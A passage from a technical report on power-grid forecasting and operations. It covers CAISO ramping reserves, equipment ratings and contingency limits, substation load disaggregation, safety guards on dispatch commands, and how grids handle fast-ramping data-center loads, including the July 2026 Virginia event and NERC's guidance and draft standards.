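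The monitor doubts that the mosaic regressions add much. When it replicated them, the mosaic variable had a statistically significant relationship with the error in only 31% of intervals. Part of the problem is the small amount of data. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, counted about 514 observations for a weekday hour and 205 for a weekend hour. An extreme quantile depends mostly on the 2.5% of observations beyond it, or about 13 for a weekday hour and five for a weekend hour.

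Jeong also found that the fitted curve produced extremely large requirements in summer, when the load forecast was far outside the range of the previous 180 days. Regressions show the same weakness in record cold. In addition, Jeong found that CAISO had selected the method using data that subtracted the forecast for the wrong interval. The monitor recommended considering a return to the histogram until a better model was ready, but CAISO kept the regression and limits its requirements with caps based on the highest 1% of recent errors. In 2025 the caps cut the upward 15-minute requirement in about 7% of intervals, when about 1% would be expected.

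The clearest failure is in the hourly tests of participants, where CAISO uses the same regression. The target is 95% coverage, but coverage in 2025 was only 88% to 92%. The regression is fitted to errors that develop over 45 to 55 minutes, while the tests use forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead. Coverage was worst for the last part of each hour, where this mismatch is largest. Fitting the regression to errors at each test's lead time would address this.

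### Why operators still adjust the forecast

The market monitor's broader criticism is that the product hardly changes dispatch. In 2025, only 0.4% of 15-minute intervals had a price above zero for upward ramping capacity anywhere among the participants that passed the tests. Payments for covering forecast error totaled $4.1 million that year, compared with the $8.45 billion cost of serving CAISO's own load.

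A price of zero may mean that ramping capacity is plentiful. Batteries supplied 62% of the upward capacity, and they can change output almost instantly. But CAISO's operators evidently do not rely on the product. Between 6 and 7 p.m., they raised the load forecast in the 15-minute market by an average of 1,400 MW, compared with 430 MW in the five-minute market. They also started extra generators manually. Raising the forecast brings more capacity online, but it hides reserve inside the forecast, like the inflated forecasts that Hong and Lee called "fake safety". Anyone scoring CAISO's load model has to use the forecast from before this adjustment.

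The monitor explains that the product looks only 15 minutes ahead, while the operators worry about the next few hours. The two findings are consistent because a fleet with many batteries can easily cover an unexpected change over 15 minutes but may run out of stored energy before a long evening ramp ends. The monitor recommends a new real-time product that looks one to four hours ahead.

So far, CAISO has added a product at the day-ahead stage. Its extended day-ahead market, which launched on May 1, 2026 (CAISO, *Monthly EDAM Performance Report*, 2026), buys imbalance reserve to cover net-load errors between the day-ahead and 15-minute forecasts. CAISO had planned to size this reserve at the 97.5% quantile but chose 90% shortly before the launch. The monitor thinks even 90% may prove too high in many hours, since operators used the 97.5% level for their own day-ahead adjustments on only 4%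 of days in 2025. It also points out that without a longer real-time product, nothing ensures that this reserve stays unused until the evening peak.

### Training forecasts to reduce ramping cost

A different approach is to train the forecast itself on what its errors cost. Pervez and Knio (2025), in *Integrated Learning and Optimization for Ramping Cost Minimization*, did this for load and wind forecasts one hour ahead. At each training step, a small neural network forecasts both quantities, and a dispatch calculation turns the forecasts into generator schedules. A second dispatch uses the actual load and wind. The loss is the cost of moving each generator from the first schedule to the second:

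loss = Σ c × [φ(up) × max(p(actual) − p(forecast), 0) + φ(down) × max(p(forecast) − p(actual), 0)]

Here p(forecast) and p(actual) are a generator's output in the two schedules, c is its price, and φ(up) and φ(down) are the penalties for raising and lowering output at short notice, with φ(up) the larger. The full version adds the same terms for power from neighboring grids. The computer calculates how a small change in each forecast would change the schedule, then adjusts the forecasting network to lower the cost.

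Pervez and Knio tested the method on two standard artificial grids, one with 14 nodes and seven generators and one with 118 nodes and 19 generators, with renewables supplying 30%, 40% or 50%. They scaled load data from ISO New England to fit the grids and created the wind data by varying recorded wind speeds. In all six cases, the correction cost was lower than with a network trained for accuracy. On the larger grid, it was also lower than with an accuracy-trained load forecast and a perfect wind forecast. This is possible because a wind forecast that is too low has the same effect on the schedule as a load forecast that is too high, so errors in the two forecasts can offset each other.

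The networks achieved this mainly by forecasting too much load, because the loss penalizes under-forecasts more heavily. The natural comparison would be an ordinary network trained with pinball loss at the same cost ratio, but Pervez and Knio compared their method only with networks trained for accuracy. The benefit of including dispatch in training therefore remains unclear.

The evidence is also limited. In the smaller case, the model was trained on five days of data and tested on the next two, at most 48 hours from a single week. Despite the paper's title, the dispatch model has no ramp-rate limits. It solves each hour separately and lets any generator move to any output within its range, so "ramping cost" here means the price of real-time corrections. A low-cost schedule in this model could require Unit A to rise 100 MW in 15 minutes, when it can rise only 75 MW in that time. An operator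 interested in the method should first add the ramp constraint between intervals, then test it on at least a year of data that includes steep evening climbs.

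## Enforcing load limits and equipment ratings

Ramp rates limit how fast generators can change their output, while lines and transformers limit how much of that output can reach customers. Generators that keep up with every change in load can therefore still overload the lines and transformers.

### Where the limits come from

Heat limits transformers as well as lines, because the insulation on a transformer's windings wears out faster at high temperatures. A transformer warms slowly, so it can carry more than its normal rating for a few hours, though this shortens its life. Owners usually rate equipment in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which include the reactive power that motors and other devices need. If a load's power factor (the ratio of MW to MVA) is 0.9, a 60 MVA transformer can deliver only 54 MW.

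According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard FAC-011-4* (2020), high voltage limits mostly protect equipment, while low voltage limits guard against instability, voltage collapse and relays that operate when they should not. Stability limits keep generators turning in step after a fault.

Since April 2024, the official definition of a system operating limit has covered equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits, according to *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce US grid standards.

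### Surviving the loss of any one element

NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* requires flows to stay within normal ratings when everything is in service. They may rise to an emergency rating only if the operator can bring them back down within the time that rating allows. The methodology also requires flows on the remaining equipment to stay within emergency ratings after the simulated loss of any single generator, line or transformer.

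Suppose a district gets its power over two identical lines, each with a normal rating of 300 MW and an emergency rating of 360 MW. Together they could carry 600 MW, but the district's load has to stay at or below 360 MW because if one line fails, the other must carry all of it.

Now suppose the forecast is 350 MW and the load reaches 380 MW. Each line carries 190 MW, less than two thirds of its normal rating, so no meter shows an overload. But if either line failed, the other would have to carry all 380 MW, so the grid is already outside its limits. The operator has to reduce the flow before a line fails.

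### Ratings that change with the weather

A transmission line can carry less power in hot, still air, which cools it poorly, and more in cold or windy conditions. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), known as Order 881, requires transmission providers to adjust line ratings for air temperature. Operators need hourly ratings based on temperature forecasts for the next 10 days, and seasonal ratings beyond that, according to *FERC Order 881 Conforming Manual Changes* (Nice, 2026).

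PJM became the first grid operator to comply with FERC Order 881 on March 4, 2026. It uses temperature forecasts for 47 regions, according to T&D World's *PJM Implements Ambient-Air Adjusted Transmission Line Ratings Under FERC Order 881*. RTO Insider reports that FERC gave MISO an extension of almost three years and New England a delay of 17 months. Ampacimon, a vendor quoted by Utility Dive, puts the capacity gain over fixed ratings at 15% to 40%. PJM's gain is probably smaller, because it had already been adjusting ratings for temperature for years.

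Under this rule the rating is also a forecast, and it depends on the same temperature as the load forecast does. Suppose that for each degree Celsius of warming, the load in an area supplied by a single line rises by 10 MW and the line's rating falls by 4 MW.

| | Load | Rating | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 470 MW | 500 MW | 30 MW |
| 3°C hotter than forecast | 500 MW | 488 MW | −12 MW |

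If an operator updates the load but keeps the old rating, the line appears exactly full when it is overloaded by 12 MW. On a winter evening, the errors in load and rating partly cancel because colder air raises both. The margin should therefore be based on past errors in spare capacity (rating minus load), hour by hour, just as reserves are based on the combined errors of load, wind and solar.

### Dividing an area's forecast among substations

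Operators usually forecast load for whole zones, but checking a line or transformer requires the load at each substation. The common method multiplies the zone's forecast by each substation's share of past load. *Mechanism-Dependent Antagonism of Auxiliary Information in Substation-Level Load Disaggregation* covers the general case, in which a substation serves several regions:

substation load = Σ (region's load × share of that load the substation serves)

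Each region's shares add up to one, so any load that the method wrongly gives to one substation is missing from others.

PJM used to take each substation's share of zonal load for its day-ahead market from 8 a.m. a week earlier and apply it to all 24 hours. *Day-ahead Zonal Load Bus Distribution Factors* (Martin, 2023) gives an example in which a substation's share was 3.3% at 8 a.m. but 2.5% overnight. If the zone draws 4,000 MW overnight, the method assigns that substation 132 MW instead of 100 MW.

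PJM's *Limitations of Day-ahead Zonal Load Bus Distribution Factors* (2022) points out that large customers with constant demand make this worse. Suppose a data center always draws 100 MW in a zone that draws 5,000 MW at 8 a.m. Its 8 a.m. share is 2%, so at an evening peak of 8,000 MW the method assigns it 160 MW. The other substations together are assigned 60 MW too little, at the hour when their transformers are most heavily loaded.

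PJM planned to switch in the third quarter of 2023 to using each load's share of zone demand from the same hour a week earlier. This removes the error caused by the time of day but not the error caused by the weather. If the zone drew 6,400 MW at that hour last week and draws 8,000 MW in today's heat, the method assigns 125 MW to a data center that drew 100 MW last week, even if its load hasn't changed.

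Utilities can forecast each substation directly instead of splitting a utility-wide forecast by historical shares. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on one utility in MISO's area with more than 100 buses, the points where local load connects to the grid. Splitting the utility's forecast produced 2.06 times the error of a forecast that repeats the load from 48 hours earlier. A single model trained on all the buses produced 0.86 times the error of that same baseline.

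The gap may exaggerate how poorly shares perform in general. With shares, the average error was 7.79 MW and the root mean squared error was 7.88 MW. The two are that close only when nearly all errors are about the same size, which suggests that some shares were wrong by a steady amount. Shares updated every week might have done much better.

When Triebe and colleagues trained separate models for three groups of similar buses and added up the bus forecasts, the average error for the utility's total load was 9% lower than when they forecast the total directly. Bus forecasts also help after a hurricane, when the operator can subtract the forecasts for disconnected buses instead of guessing their load.

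### Why local forecasts have larger errors

Forecast errors at individual substations partly cancel when their loads are added. Suppose 100 substations each draw 10 MW, and their forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 MW, or 10% of load. The total is 1,000 MW, and its error has a standard deviation of √100 × 1 = 10 MW, or 1%. Real errors cancel less because neighboring substations have the same weather.

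*Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect over a year of day-ahead forecasts. It counts an hour as high-demand if load per meter reached 80% of a recent near-peak level. The table shows the high-demand MAPE for Chronos-2, the most accurate of the tested models in those hours.

| Level | Number tested | Average error | Worst single case |
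|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss postal areas | 115 | 4.53% | |
| UK substations | 387 | 9.45% | 39.54% |
| UK low-voltage feeders | 485 | 16.14% | 45.67% |

Part of the difference between the postal areas and the substations may arise because they are in different countries, whereas the substations and feeders are in the same utility's area.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the 65% or 70% quantile from Chronos-2 instead of the median. On feeders, this forecast was 3% worse over all hours than an average of the last seven days, but its error in high-demand hours was 31% lower. Some of that gain comes from using a high quantile, because the hours were chosen for high actual load, which favors higher forecasts. The tree ensembles in the comparison produced only a central forecast, so they did not have this advantage.

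### Why nobody should cap a forecast at the limit

Suppose a substation's transformer can carry 50 MW. The median forecast for tomorrow's peak is 48 MW, and the 90% quantile is 53 MW. The operator needs to see the 53 MW to know to move 3 MW to a neighboring substation before the peak. If the software caps every forecast at the rating, the operator sees 50 MW instead, concludes that the transformer will be full but safe, and moves nothing. With normally distributed errors, the chance of an overload is then about 30%, whereas moving 3 MW would cut it to 10%.

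An equipment rating does not affect how much power customers want to draw, so a forecast of their load should not include it. The operator compares the forecast with the rating in the next step.

A cap can also get into a model through its training data. If operators transferred load away whenever the transformer was about to overload, the recorded load never went above 50 MW, and a model trained on that record will rarely forecast more. The developer has to add the transferred load back to the record, as with load shedding.

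Capping substation loads is legitimate when building an artificial grid. *The GIST Korea Test System* (2026), a synthetic model of the Korean grid, limits most substations to 216 MW, the capacity of four 60 MVA transformers at a power factor of 0.9, and moves any excess to less loaded substations in the same province. This keeps the test grid realistic, but doing the same in a live forecast would hide an overload and add nonexistent load to other substations.

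A plausibility check looks for forecasts that cannot be right. If a 50 MW transformer has never carried more than 47 MW, a forecast of 480 MW probably has a misplaced decimal point. The check should flag it for review, keep the original value on record and use a fallback forecast in the meantime. The threshold should depend on how much the connected customers could physically draw, perhaps 80 MW here, so that a forecast of 53 MW passes. If the threshold were the transformer's rating, the check would also flag credible overload forecasts, which the operator most needs to see.

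### Five layers of enforcement

Dispatch is the first layer of enforcement. Under ERCOT's market rules (2024), each network limit in the dispatch calculation pairs a line or transformer with the failure that would overload it. The calculation uses shift factors, which give the share of a generator's output that flows over a line. Suppose a line is 20 MW over its limit, and the shift factors are 0.6 for Plant A and 0.1 for Plant B. Moving 1 MW of output from A to B lowers the flow by 0.5 MW, so clearing the overload requires moving 40 MW.

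If Plant B costs $40 per MWh more, each MW of relief costs $80 per hour. If ERCOT's maximum price for relief on this line were $60, dispatch would leave the line overloaded. A limit in the dispatch calculation therefore still needs other safeguards.

**Margins from quantile forecasts** are the second layer. Dispatch normally uses one load figure for each substation, so the operator has to subtract the margin from the limit. For the 50 MW transformer, the 90% quantile is 5 MW above the median, so the operator plans for a median load of at most 45 MW. This leads to the same 3 MW transfer.

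For a line that supplies many substations, adding up their margins would be too cautious, because their forecast errors partly cancel. The operator should instead record the errors in forecasts of the line's flow and base the margin on those.

**Real-time contingency analysis** simulates the loss of each important grid element under current conditions. It starts from the output of a state estimator, a program that combines measurements into one consistent estimate of flows and voltages. ERCOT feeds its substation forecasts into the estimator but gives them low confidence, so measured flows outweigh them wherever meters exist. A poor local forecast therefore does the most harm where there are few meters. ERCOT declares a violation if the flow after a simulated loss would exceed the emergency rating and no preset plan would relieve it in time.

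Operators act when dispatch does not clear the violation. ERCOT's measures include telling generators to follow their instructions, calling on reserve plants, starting more generators and overriding generators' dispatch limits. NERC allows plans to include manual load shedding only after all other adjustments. ERCOT also reports each month on violations that reached 125% of an emergency rating or stayed above 100% for 30 minutes, and analyzes what contributed to them. Comparing these reports with the local forecasts for the same hours would show how often forecast errors contributed.

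**Protective relays** are the last layer and use no forecast. They measure current and voltage at the equipment and disconnect it when the readings show a fault or a dangerous overload. This protects the equipment, but it either cuts off customers or pushes the flow onto other equipment, which may then trip as well. NERC requires the lowest permitted operating voltage to be at or above the level at which relays start disconnecting customers, so that the relays do not act while the voltage is within its limits.

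### When the model's output is a command

Some learned systems produce commands, such as a new output level for a generator, instead of forecasts. Capping is right for a command, because no generator can follow an impossible one. A simple guard keeps each command within the unit's limits and within one ramp step of its last output:

lower = max(minimum output, last output − ramp rate × Δt)
upper = min(maximum output, last output + ramp rate × Δt)
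guarded command = min(max(command, lower), upper)

Suppose a unit can run between 150 and 400 MW, is producing 300 MW, and can ramp at 5 MW per minute. In five minutes it can reach only 275 to 325 MW, so the guard reduces a 360 MW command to 325 MW.

ERCOT's dispatch uses the same formula for most generators and recalculates the limits within four seconds of a change in a unit's data. It starts from the unit's measured output rather than its last command. If a unit received a command for 325 MW but reached only 310 MW, a guard based on the command would next allow 350 MW, which is 40 MW above the unit's actual output and more than it can ramp in time.

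The guard leaves the grid 35 MW short of what the model planned, and something else has to supply it. Guarding each unit separately can therefore unbalance the grid even when the original commands added up to the load. A central step has to adjust all the commands together:

minimize Σ (output − command)²
subject to: total output = load
and: every output stays between its lower and upper limits
and: every line flow stays within its limit

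Suppose the load is 460 MW and supply is 35 MW short. The model scheduled a second unit to stay at 100 MW, though it can reach 115 MW in time, and a battery that can supply up to 50 MW to stay idle. The calculation covers the shortfall by raising the second unit by 15 MW and the battery by 20 MW. If the battery's line has room for only 10 MW, no solution exists, and the software must report a 10 MW shortage to the operator.

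*Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) combines a guard of this kind with a central balance correction on a test grid with six generators. It also has a stricter setting that allows only 35% of the normal ramp step. This setting would limit the unit in the example to 308.75 MW and leave more than 51 MW for other units to supply, so a tighter guard makes the central correction more important.

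Checking only the end of each interval is also too weak, because supply can fall short in between. Suppose a gas unit raises its output by 25 MW over five minutes while a battery cuts its output by 25 MW at once. Supply matches load at the start and end, but is 25 MW short just after the battery's output drops. *Convex Inner Approximations for Safe AC Dispatch With Device Dynamics* (2026) treats a total-energy or end-point ramp check as insufficient, and tests unused capacity, ramping and network safety together.

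*Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) puts a similar safety layer between the dispatch software and a small direct-current grid. The layer penalizes both unnecessary load shedding and departures from the original commands. The paper tests it in four simulated scenarios with severe disturbances, which is sensible because the layer has little to correct in normal operation. No safety layer of this kind can catch a command that is feasible but wrong. If the grid needs 325 MW from the unit and the model's command is 310 MW, the command passes every check on that unit.

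### Dominion's test in outage planning

Load forecasts also help utilities decide when they can take a line out of service. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, has about 70 GW of connection requests from large customers, mostly data centers, and building new lines for them requires switching off existing ones. With one line already out, the grid must still survive the loss of another. Planners commonly test for this on every day of a future month, using that month's forecast peak load.

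In *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026), Debnath, Ghosh and colleagues at Dominion asked how many more planned outages would pass with weekly or daily peaks. They trained several models on daily peak load and tested them on a held-out year. LightGBM, a tree ensemble, had the lowest MAPE, 6.5%. They took the highest daily forecast in each week and month as the weekly and monthly peaks, then simulated the planned outages from December 2026 to May 2027, keeping the network, outage requests and reliability criteria the same. The table shows the share of requests that passed on every day of their planned duration.

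| Month | Monthly peak | Weekly peak | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 26% | 29% | 32% |
| January | 22% | 57% | 65% |
| February | 33% | 55% | 63% |
| March | 67% | 75% | 69% |
| April | 50% | 62% | 66% |
| May | 34% | 45% | 58% |

In some months, a much larger share of short outages passed with daily peaks than with monthly ones. In May, the pass rate for outages of up to 10 days rose from 55% to 82%.

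Most of this gain was almost certain in advance. The monthly peak is the highest of the daily forecasts, so the daily case nearly always has less load, which usually means fewer overloads. In March, however, daily peaks did worse than weekly ones, probably because the mix of running generators also changes with load, which can raise the flow on some lines as load falls.

The study does not show whether the additional approvals are safe. A forecast made months ahead cannot identify the coldest day in February, so it predicts close to the typical load for each day. Planning for the monthly peak every day covers a cold snap whenever it comes, and planning with daily forecasts loses much of that protection. The 6.5% error averages about 1,200 MW and may be larger in service, because the model uses each day's peak temperature, which nobody knows months ahead.

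Dominion reviews each outage again as the date approaches, with updated forecasts in the last 10 days, so a wrong early approval would more likely lead to a late cancellation than to an overload. Late cancellations are expensive when construction crews are booked. Debnath and colleagues leave forecast uncertainty to future work. The obvious next test is to rerun the daily case with each day's 90% quantile and count how many of the additional outages still pass.

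## Data centers and other large loads with fast ramps

Dominion's planning model predicts load from each day's peak temperature. But most of the new connections Dominion has to plan for are data centers, whose demand depends mainly on the computing jobs they run. Data center load already equals 27% of the area's previous record peak, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides from PJM and Dominion.

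### Why computing loads are hard to forecast

Ordinary load is predictable largely because many small errors cancel. In the earlier example, 100 substations with independent errors of 10% had a combined error of only 1%. If the same 1,000 MW goes to two 500 MW data centers, each with an independent 10% error, the combined error is √2 × 50 = 71 MW, or 7%. If both sites work on the same training job, their errors move together and the combined error is the full 10%.

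The usual inputs, temperature and the calendar, are also less useful for forecasting these loads. Temperature affects how much power cooling equipment uses, but neither input helps predict when a company will start training a model. A cryptocurrency mine may switch off when power is expensive. The owner of a data center that rents space to many tenants may not know their plans. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline for utilities and large customers, reports that some sites in Texas changed from data centers to cryptocurrency mines after receiving approval to connect.

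Demand can also change too fast for operators to respond. NERC describes large loads that can ramp by hundreds of megawatts in seconds, and computing loads whose power swings from second to second. At MISO, automatic generation control runs every four seconds, so it cannot follow a swing that reverses every second.

Data centers can also drop off the grid together. A site's backup system switches the site to batteries or generators when the incoming voltage leaves a set range. A single fault lowers the voltage across a district, so many sites can switch at once.

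### The loss of 3,800 MW on July 22, 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor came loose from its fitting on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Dominion's preliminary explanation is that badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Protective relays isolated the fault within two to three cycles, or at most 0.05 seconds, as designed. Because many faults are temporary, automatic equipment then tried to put the line back into service. This fault persisted, and each attempt caused another one.

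The first 2,970 MW of data center load left the grid about 24 seconds after the line first opened. The area's lines and voltage-raising capacitors were then serving much less load, so the voltage rose, causing another 1,099 MW to leave. Wharton gives the total as about 3,800 MW, although the two waves add up to 4,069 MW. PJM's readings show a drop of 3,779 MW that was complete before the second wave in Dominion's timeline, so the clocks or meters do not quite match. Dominion's area lost about 22% of its load.

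PJM's area control error went from −246 MW to +3,928 MW in one minute, and the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. This was well within the limit for the eastern grid, where NERC's rules expect generators to run continuously at anything below 60.5 Hz. The same loss would matter more in Texas, where the grid is smaller and ERCOT's limit is 60.4 Hz. PJM brought the control error back within its limit in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within 30 minutes. The head of a sensor company told McLaughlin (2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*) that households in Northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and noises from their air conditioners.

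PJM calls this the largest such event it has experienced. Faults in the same area had caused losses of about 1,500 MW in July 2024 and again in February 2025. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the sites were too sensitive and "should not disconnect from the grid" for a fault that the relays had cleared normally.

A load forecast cannot predict a broken fitting, but the resulting loss of load can distort later forecasts. A model that starts from the latest readings would have carried the 3,800 MW drop forward just as the data centers were about to reconnect. Operators can avoid this by forecasting the affected sites separately, using their load before the fault and their expected reconnection time. Developers should treat the minutes of reduced load in the training data like load shedding.

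NERC describes a second way for sites to drop load together. When several data centers share one computing job, a voltage dip at one of them can interrupt the job and cut demand at all of them, including sites far from the fault. NERC notes that this cause is not well documented. Operators therefore need to know which sites share jobs as well as which share a line.

### Combining customer schedules with a statistical forecast

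| Part of the demand | Best source |
|---|---|
| Steady base load and regular daily patterns | Past meter readings |
| Cooling | Past readings and the weather forecast |
| Start and end of large jobs, maintenance, new buildings | The customer's schedule |
| Planned switches to on-site generation | The customer's schedule |
| Grid faults and crashed jobs | None, so reserves have to cover them |

A model that uses recent readings adapts to a change in use after the change happens, as in the research cluster that Yao and colleagues studied. It cannot predict the first hour of a new job. NERC concludes that the best short-term forecast would come directly from whoever controls the site's demand.

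The operator can add these schedules to its own forecast in four steps.

1. Subtract the large sites' metered load from the area's load history.
2. Train the usual weather-based model on what remains.
3. Forecast each large site from its schedule, corrected for how the site has followed past schedules.
4. Add the site forecasts to the weather-based forecast.

Skipping the first step counts the sites twice, because a model trained on total load already includes a typical amount of data center demand. Adding a 400 MW schedule on top could make the forecast almost 400 MW too high.

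Forecasters should give the customer's schedule more weight at longer lead times. The latest meter reading is usually the better guide five minutes ahead, unless the customer has announced a change. The schedule is usually better a day ahead, provided the customer has kept to it in the past.

A site's average draw is not enough to correct its schedule. Suppose a site schedules 400 MW every hour and draws 340 MW on average. It might draw 340 MW all the time, or it might draw the full 400 MW in 85% of hours and nothing in the rest because jobs fail or finish early.

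| | Always 340 MW | 400 MW or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average draw | 340 MW | 340 MW |
| Average error of a 340 MW forecast | 0 MW | 102 MW |
| Average error of a 400 MW forecast | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Largest sudden drop | none | 400 MW |

The second site never draws 340 MW, so the operator should forecast 400 MW and hold enough downward reserve to cover the loss of the full load.

The same comparison is useful for connection requests. A site's requested capacity is the most its owner expects to need, often after years of construction, so it is a poor forecast of next week's load. NERC asks customers for a schedule of how many megawatts they will add each month or year, and advises operators to compare each site's behavior with its forecasts once the site is in service. It acknowledges that customers cannot always forecast demand perfectly, and its advice on short-term forecasting includes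 no accuracy target. An operator should therefore keep its own record for each site, showing at least the ratio of actual to scheduled load, the largest deviations above and below schedule, and how many minutes early or late each announced ramp began.

### NERC's guideline for large loads

The May 2026 guideline is voluntary. NERC recommends that large customers supply:

- **Forecasts** of their demand from as little as five minutes to as much as seven days ahead, with advance notice of planned step changes.
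- **Live measurements** of real power, reactive power and voltage, if the transmission owner does not already collect them.
- **A contact** whom operators can reach at any hour.

Before a site enters service, the transmission owner and grid operators should test how fast it can ramp and how much power it can draw. They should also check that its live data arrive correctly and that the load forecast includes it. Many sites grow in stages over months or years, so they have to repeat some tests at each stage. Forecasters can use the measured maximum draw as a physical ceiling when checking whether a forecast is plausible.

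Connection requirements should include ramp limits. At a minimum, NERC wants limits in units such as MW per minute, both for normal operation and for the period after a disturbance. It leaves transmission owners and balancing authorities to set the numbers, which they can base on what their generators can do.

The small fleet in the ramping example could increase its output by 170 MW in 15 minutes. If the rest of the area's load is due to rise by 110 MW and the operator keeps 30 MW for forecast errors, all large customers together can add at most 30 MW, or 2 MW per minute. Three sites that were each allowed 2 MW per minute could add 90 MW in the same period.

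At 2 MW per minute, a 400 MW site would take more than three hours to reach full power. Few customers would accept that, and it would often be unnecessary because, with a few hours' notice, the operator could start another plant and allow a faster ramp. A low limit therefore makes sense for unannounced changes, with a higher one for changes the customer schedules in advance.

**The largest sudden loss of load** should factor into unit commitment and reserve planning, much as the largest generator already does. The largest past event is a poor guide to its size. In PJM, planning for 1,500 MW, the size of the 2024 and 2025 events, would have fallen 2,300 MW short of the July 2026 loss. NERC recommends simulating the loss instead, which requires accurate models of the voltage at which each site disconnects. Operators should also test for these losses in real-time contingency analysis.

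Balancing a sudden loss of load requires generation that can be turned down quickly. NERC warns that if the operator shuts plants down to do this, there may be too little generation when the sites reconnect. If the 3,800 MW lost in Virginia had returned evenly over 30 minutes, load would have risen by 127 MW per minute, compared with the average of 72 MW per minute that California's operator projected for its evening ramp. Agreements should therefore limit how fast sites reconnect as well as how fast they ramp in normal operation.

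NERC also warns that most current balancing measures cover periods of 30 minutes or longer, so they may miss risks from swings within a minute. In the July event, PJM had an imbalance of almost 4,000 MW and still met the standard easily, because the standard allows 30 minutes to recover. A site that swings up and down by 200 MW every few seconds could go undetected because the swings average out. Operators with large computing loads need to record and review control error and site demand at intervals of seconds.

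### The Level 3 alert of May 4, 2026

NERC issues alerts at three levels, and the third contains what it calls essential actions. In an earlier Level 2 alert on large loads, it had found that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) followed on May 4 with seven actions. The first asks planners to collect the following data about each site:

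- minimum and maximum demand by season, and planned growth
- the split between computing equipment and other load, such as cooling
- the fastest expected ramps up and down, in MW per minute
- the settings of backup systems and protective relays, including when the site would reconnect
- on-site generation and when the site would use it
- what the site is for, such as AI training or cryptocurrency mining

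Other actions include studying which faults could cause many sites to drop, installing fault recorders, and setting up direct communication between control rooms and sites. Before a site enters service, NERC wants it tested at full load and at no load where possible, and with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal. The computing equipment should be installed and running during the tests, since tests with other equipment would not show how the site's servers and backup systems respond.

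This data is more useful for planning than for daily forecasting, because a maximum ramp rate helps an operator size reserves but not predict when the ramp will happen.

Recipients of the alert had to acknowledge it by May 11 and report their progress by August 3, but unlike with a mandatory standard, they face no penalty for not taking the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes the actions as ones companies "must implement", which overstates the alert's legal force. The alert went to utilities, planners and grid operators, not to data centers, which had no duties under NERC's standards.

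The responses could still be informative because NERC asked each organization whether its practices already included each action and, if not, whether it planned to change them in 2026, 2027, 2028 or later. NERC has to send FERC an anonymized summary of the answers. It does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

### Proposed mandatory standards and the Texas rule

On July 16, 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for computing loads by December 31, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. The package that NERC (2026) released for comment contained three new standards, covering connection studies and modeling data, operational data and communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring. The standard on operational data and communications matters most to forecasters because it could make the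 voluntary sharing of operating data mandatory.

NERC's draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards become mandatory only if FERC approves them.

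The proposed reliability standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC's working threshold in May was 20 MW at 60 kV. The higher threshold spares smaller companies the paperwork, but ten uncovered 45 MW sites could then drop 450 MW of load together. A grid operator with many such sites would have to set its own data requirements in connection agreements.

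This first phase does not set minimum requirements for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a short disturbance in voltage or frequency. PJM expects NERC to add them in 2027. Until then, protection against another event like the one in Virginia will depend mainly on what utilities and regional operators require.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, drew up ride-through requirements for large electronic loads in November 2025. *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the first sites built to the state's new standard are about to start operating. A ride-through rule determines whether a site stays connected during a fault. It does not limit how fast the site may ramp when the grid is normal, so a utility that needs such a limit has to write it separately.

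### How a site can smooth its own power

In a large AI training job, thousands of processors repeatedly calculate on their own shares of the data and then pause to exchange results, which takes much less power. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), which NERC cites, examines the resulting power swings using production data. The swings grow with the size of the job and can damage grid equipment if their frequency matches one at which the equipment naturally vibrates. The study considers remedies in software, in the processors and in the data center's electrical equipment, and recommends combining them.

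To compare the remedies in a simplified case, suppose a site alternates between drawing 200 MW for 1.5 seconds while calculating and 80 MW for 0.5 seconds while exchanging results. Its average draw is 170 MW.

| Method | Swing on the grid | Extra power used on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 MW | none |
| Software: run filler calculations during the pauses | 0 MW | 30 MW (18%) |
| Hardware: keep the processors' total at 160 MW or more | 40 MW | 20 MW (12%) |
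| Battery: hold the grid draw at 170 MW | 0 MW | conversion losses only |

Filler calculations need no new equipment, but they waste power and can slow the real job if they do not stop in time. Setting a minimum power level in the processors wastes less power in this example but removes only part of the swing. The battery wastes little, but it needs a high power rating to absorb 90 MW during each pause. It needs almost no storage capacity, because each cycle moves only 12.5 kWh.

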